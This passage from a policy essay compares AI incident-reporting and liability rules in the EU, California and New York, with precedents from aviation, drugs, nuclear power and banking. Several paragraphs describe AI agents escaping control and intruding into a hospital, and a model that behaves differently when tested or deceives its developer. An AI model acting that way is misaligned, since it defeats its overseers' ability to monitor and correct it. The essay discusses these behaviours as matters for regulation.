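The hospital has the strictest deadlines. Under EU data protection law, it must notify the French regulator within 72 hours of learning that someone has accessed personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. EU cybersecurity rules can require a first warning within 24 hours. Both periods start when the hospital finds out, and none of the four sets of rules requires the developer to tell the hospital.

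If the intrusion had delayed a treatment and injured a patient, most of the uncertainty in the American states would disappear. A loss of control would have caused bodily injury, so reports would be due in both California and New York, even though the agent's behaviour and the developer's mistake would have been the same. The Code defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss may require a signatory to update its Model Report, but that report is due only when a model goes on sale, so the model in this case would have no report to update.

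A wider definition can be simple, because data protection law already treats unauthorised access as a breach in itself. Small differences in wording also have measurable effects. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites research on American states that require companies to report data breaches. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts of it even when the encryption key was also stolen. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

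### Who pays for harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, which the 1985 directive it replaces did not mention. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent to plan medication, and the agent doubles a patient's dose. The patient can sue the developer, or the agent's importer if the developer is outside the EU. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence and, if the developer refuses, presume that the agent was defective. This helps the patient against a foreign company, because withholding evidence weakens the company's case. When judging whether the agent was defective, the court must consider the agent's ability to acquire new features after sale. The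 developer also remains responsible for updates it controls.

Emergent behaviour may give the developer a defence, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The standard is objective, so a developer cannot plead ignorance of a defect that a published test would have revealed. But if no known method would have revealed the behaviour, the patient may receive no compensation. EU member states may exclude this defence under certain conditions, so a patient could be compensated in one country but not in another for the same fault.

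The directive offers almost nothing to the victims of the break-in at Lyon. Only individuals can claim, which excludes the hospital. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but not the copying of confidential files. Property and data used only for work are also excluded. Nor is a manufacturer liable for a product it has not put on the market or into service. Patients might seek compensation under data protection law, but they would first have to show that that law applies to an American company that had offered them no service.

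The hospital's remaining option is a claim under ordinary negligence law. The Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025. A French court would probably apply French law, since the damage occurred in France. If the developer had no assets there, the hospital would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment, and no treaty between the EU and the United States guarantees enforcement.

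Governments have settled such questions for other dangerous technologies. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is liable for the damage it causes on the ground, without proof of fault. Canada relied on the convention after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over its north in 1978, and the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. AI has no comparable treaty. The Paris Declaration only recognises that responsibility needs clarifying, and its stated aims include both legal certainty for AI companies and protection for victims.

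### Drugs, aircraft, reactors and banks

The frontier duties are less new than a comparison with lathes suggests, because makers of drugs and aircraft already have duties that apply before a product is sold. In the United States, a drug company must submit its plans to the Food and Drug Administration and wait 30 days before it first gives a new drug to people. If an unexpected reaction then kills a volunteer and the drug may be the cause, the company has seven days to report it, even if the drug is years from sale. An aircraft manufacturer needs an experimental certificate before it flies a prototype.

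Some regulators already place inspectors inside the companies they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and American regulators have long kept examiners at the largest banks. The SAFE AI Act's plan to put government evaluators inside AI companies follows the same practice. Nuclear operators must also report certain events within one, four or eight hours, including some shutdowns in which nobody was in danger.

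Aviation has the best-known system for reporting near misses. Pilots and other staff send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish the people who file them. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim illustrate the value of such information with a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A system limited to serious harm would have missed nearly all of these incidents.

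The scheme is hard to copy. American railways set up a similar one, also run by NASA, and only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers may be more like the railways, since they compete fiercely and have almost no unions to help run a scheme. The office receiving reports would also have to be one that developers do not fear. CAISI has the advantage that it cannot fine anyone, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which took Anthropic's models offline in June.

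Even the developer's power to set its own risk limits has a precedent in banking, though not an encouraging one. From 1996, international rules let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses, and later extended this to loans. Regulators had to approve the models, but the results still varied widely between banks with similar risks. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators agreed that a bank's own models may not bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure given by a standard formula. An AI regulator could similarly let developers choose their own tests but require them to treat a model as dangerous if it scored above a set threshold on a common test.

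Frontier AI poses some problems that drug and aircraft regulators have not faced. Those regulators know roughly who is at risk in a test, because a drug trial has a list of volunteers and a test flight has a planned route. It is harder to know who an escaped AI agent might harm, because the agent can reach almost any computer on the internet.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. But engineers had written that software, and investigators could find the code and the people responsible. A frontier model can acquire such behaviour without anyone intending it. California's duty to report a model that deceives its developer therefore has no close equivalent in the rules for drugs, aircraft, reactors or banks.

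### What the duties cost

There seems to be no reliable public estimate of the total cost of the frontier duties. The best-known official figures concern a different part of the AI Act. In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. These percentages do not apply to frontier models, which cost far more to train and whose developers already do much of the testing for their own reasons.

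Preparing reports is probably a small part of the total cost. If lawyers and engineers spend 100 hours on a report at $500 an hour, it costs $50,000, or $250,000 for reports to five authorities. OpenAI's search of its logs, at over $500,000 a day, would cost more than $180 million if it continued for a year. But OpenAI would need to find and stop escaped agents even if no law required a report, so only some of that spending is a cost of regulation.

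Under the New York State Senate's bill, large developers pay proportional shares of the new regulatory office's running costs. If the office spent $6 million a year and six developers had equal shares, each would pay $1 million. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years.

Tam advises businesses that only use frontier models to review their contracts with AI developers, restrict what AI systems may do, and make sure they can switch off autonomous functions. A regional hospital may find this harder than a frontier developer would, because it has fewer lawyers and engineers.

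The scarcest resource after a break-in is the attention of the people who understand what happened. In the first three days, the engineers who could complete a fifth form are the same ones who should be fixing the vulnerability, and taking them away from that work is a better argument against duplicate forms than the legal fees.

### One report for several authorities

A common form would be easy to design because the existing ones require similar information. California and New York require the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The Code's first report covers the date and the description in more detail. A developer could use the EU's form everywhere if it had extra boxes for the reason and internal use. The Commission published a template for reports under the Code in November 2025, according to MLex.

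Deadlines are harder to combine. A single report would have to meet the shortest deadline that applied. For the break-in at Lyon, that would be New York's 72 hours if the model had deceived its developer. The company could meet that deadline with a brief first notice and later send every authority the same fuller account.

Somebody also has to pass each report on to the responsible agencies. In the United States, companies report oil spills and many railway accidents to a single National Response Center, run by the Coast Guard, which forwards the reports. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar entry point for reports under several EU cybersecurity and data protection laws. An international version for AI would need rules on secrecy, since a report may reveal an unrepaired weakness in a hospital's software.

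Shared definitions would help authorities compare the reports they receive. In April 2025, the Financial Stability Board published a common format for reporting operational incidents at financial firms. Countries can adopt it without changing who must report or when. The OECD has drawn up a common framework for reporting AI incidents, and the European Commission seeks to align with it where possible in its draft guidance on Article 73.

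Equivalence is the strongest form of coordination, because one authority accepts compliance with another's rules. Like California, New York has a provision for federal standards, but New York still requires a copy of each report. This keeps the state informed and only requires the developer to send one extra email. If legislators extended these provisions to European rules, they could keep the existing test of substantial equivalence to stop developers from choosing a weak standard.

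### The danger of agreeing too early

The strongest objection to aligning these rules across countries is that governments may settle on the wrong one. Ziosi and colleagues raise the danger of acting too early with AI laws in general. That danger is greater when governments coordinate, because an error shared by several jurisdictions is harder to correct than one made by a single legislature. Each government can point to the others as a reason not to change the rule, and companies that have built their procedures around it will resist revising it.

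Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. New York and California now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York also adopted California's four categories of incident. The Hugging Face breach, which happened less than four months after the signing, fell below California's threshold. Aligning the two laws saved companies some work, but it also gave New York's law the same gap.

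If governments wait, however, and each writes its own definition first, the reports will be hard to compare, and comparing them is how governments would learn which definition works best. They can reduce this problem by standardising the reporting form and contact points early, while agreeing only on the minimum that companies must report. Civil aviation has a further safeguard for common international standards: a government that cannot or will not apply one can notify the International Civil Aviation Organization of the difference, so other countries know where it departs from the standard.

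How easily a government can correct a mistake also depends on the details of its law. California's Department of Technology must review some definitions every year, but not the definition of an incident. New York's new office can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. It could perhaps use that power to require developers to report near misses without waiting for the legislature, although a developer might argue in court that only the legislature can widen the definition of an incident.
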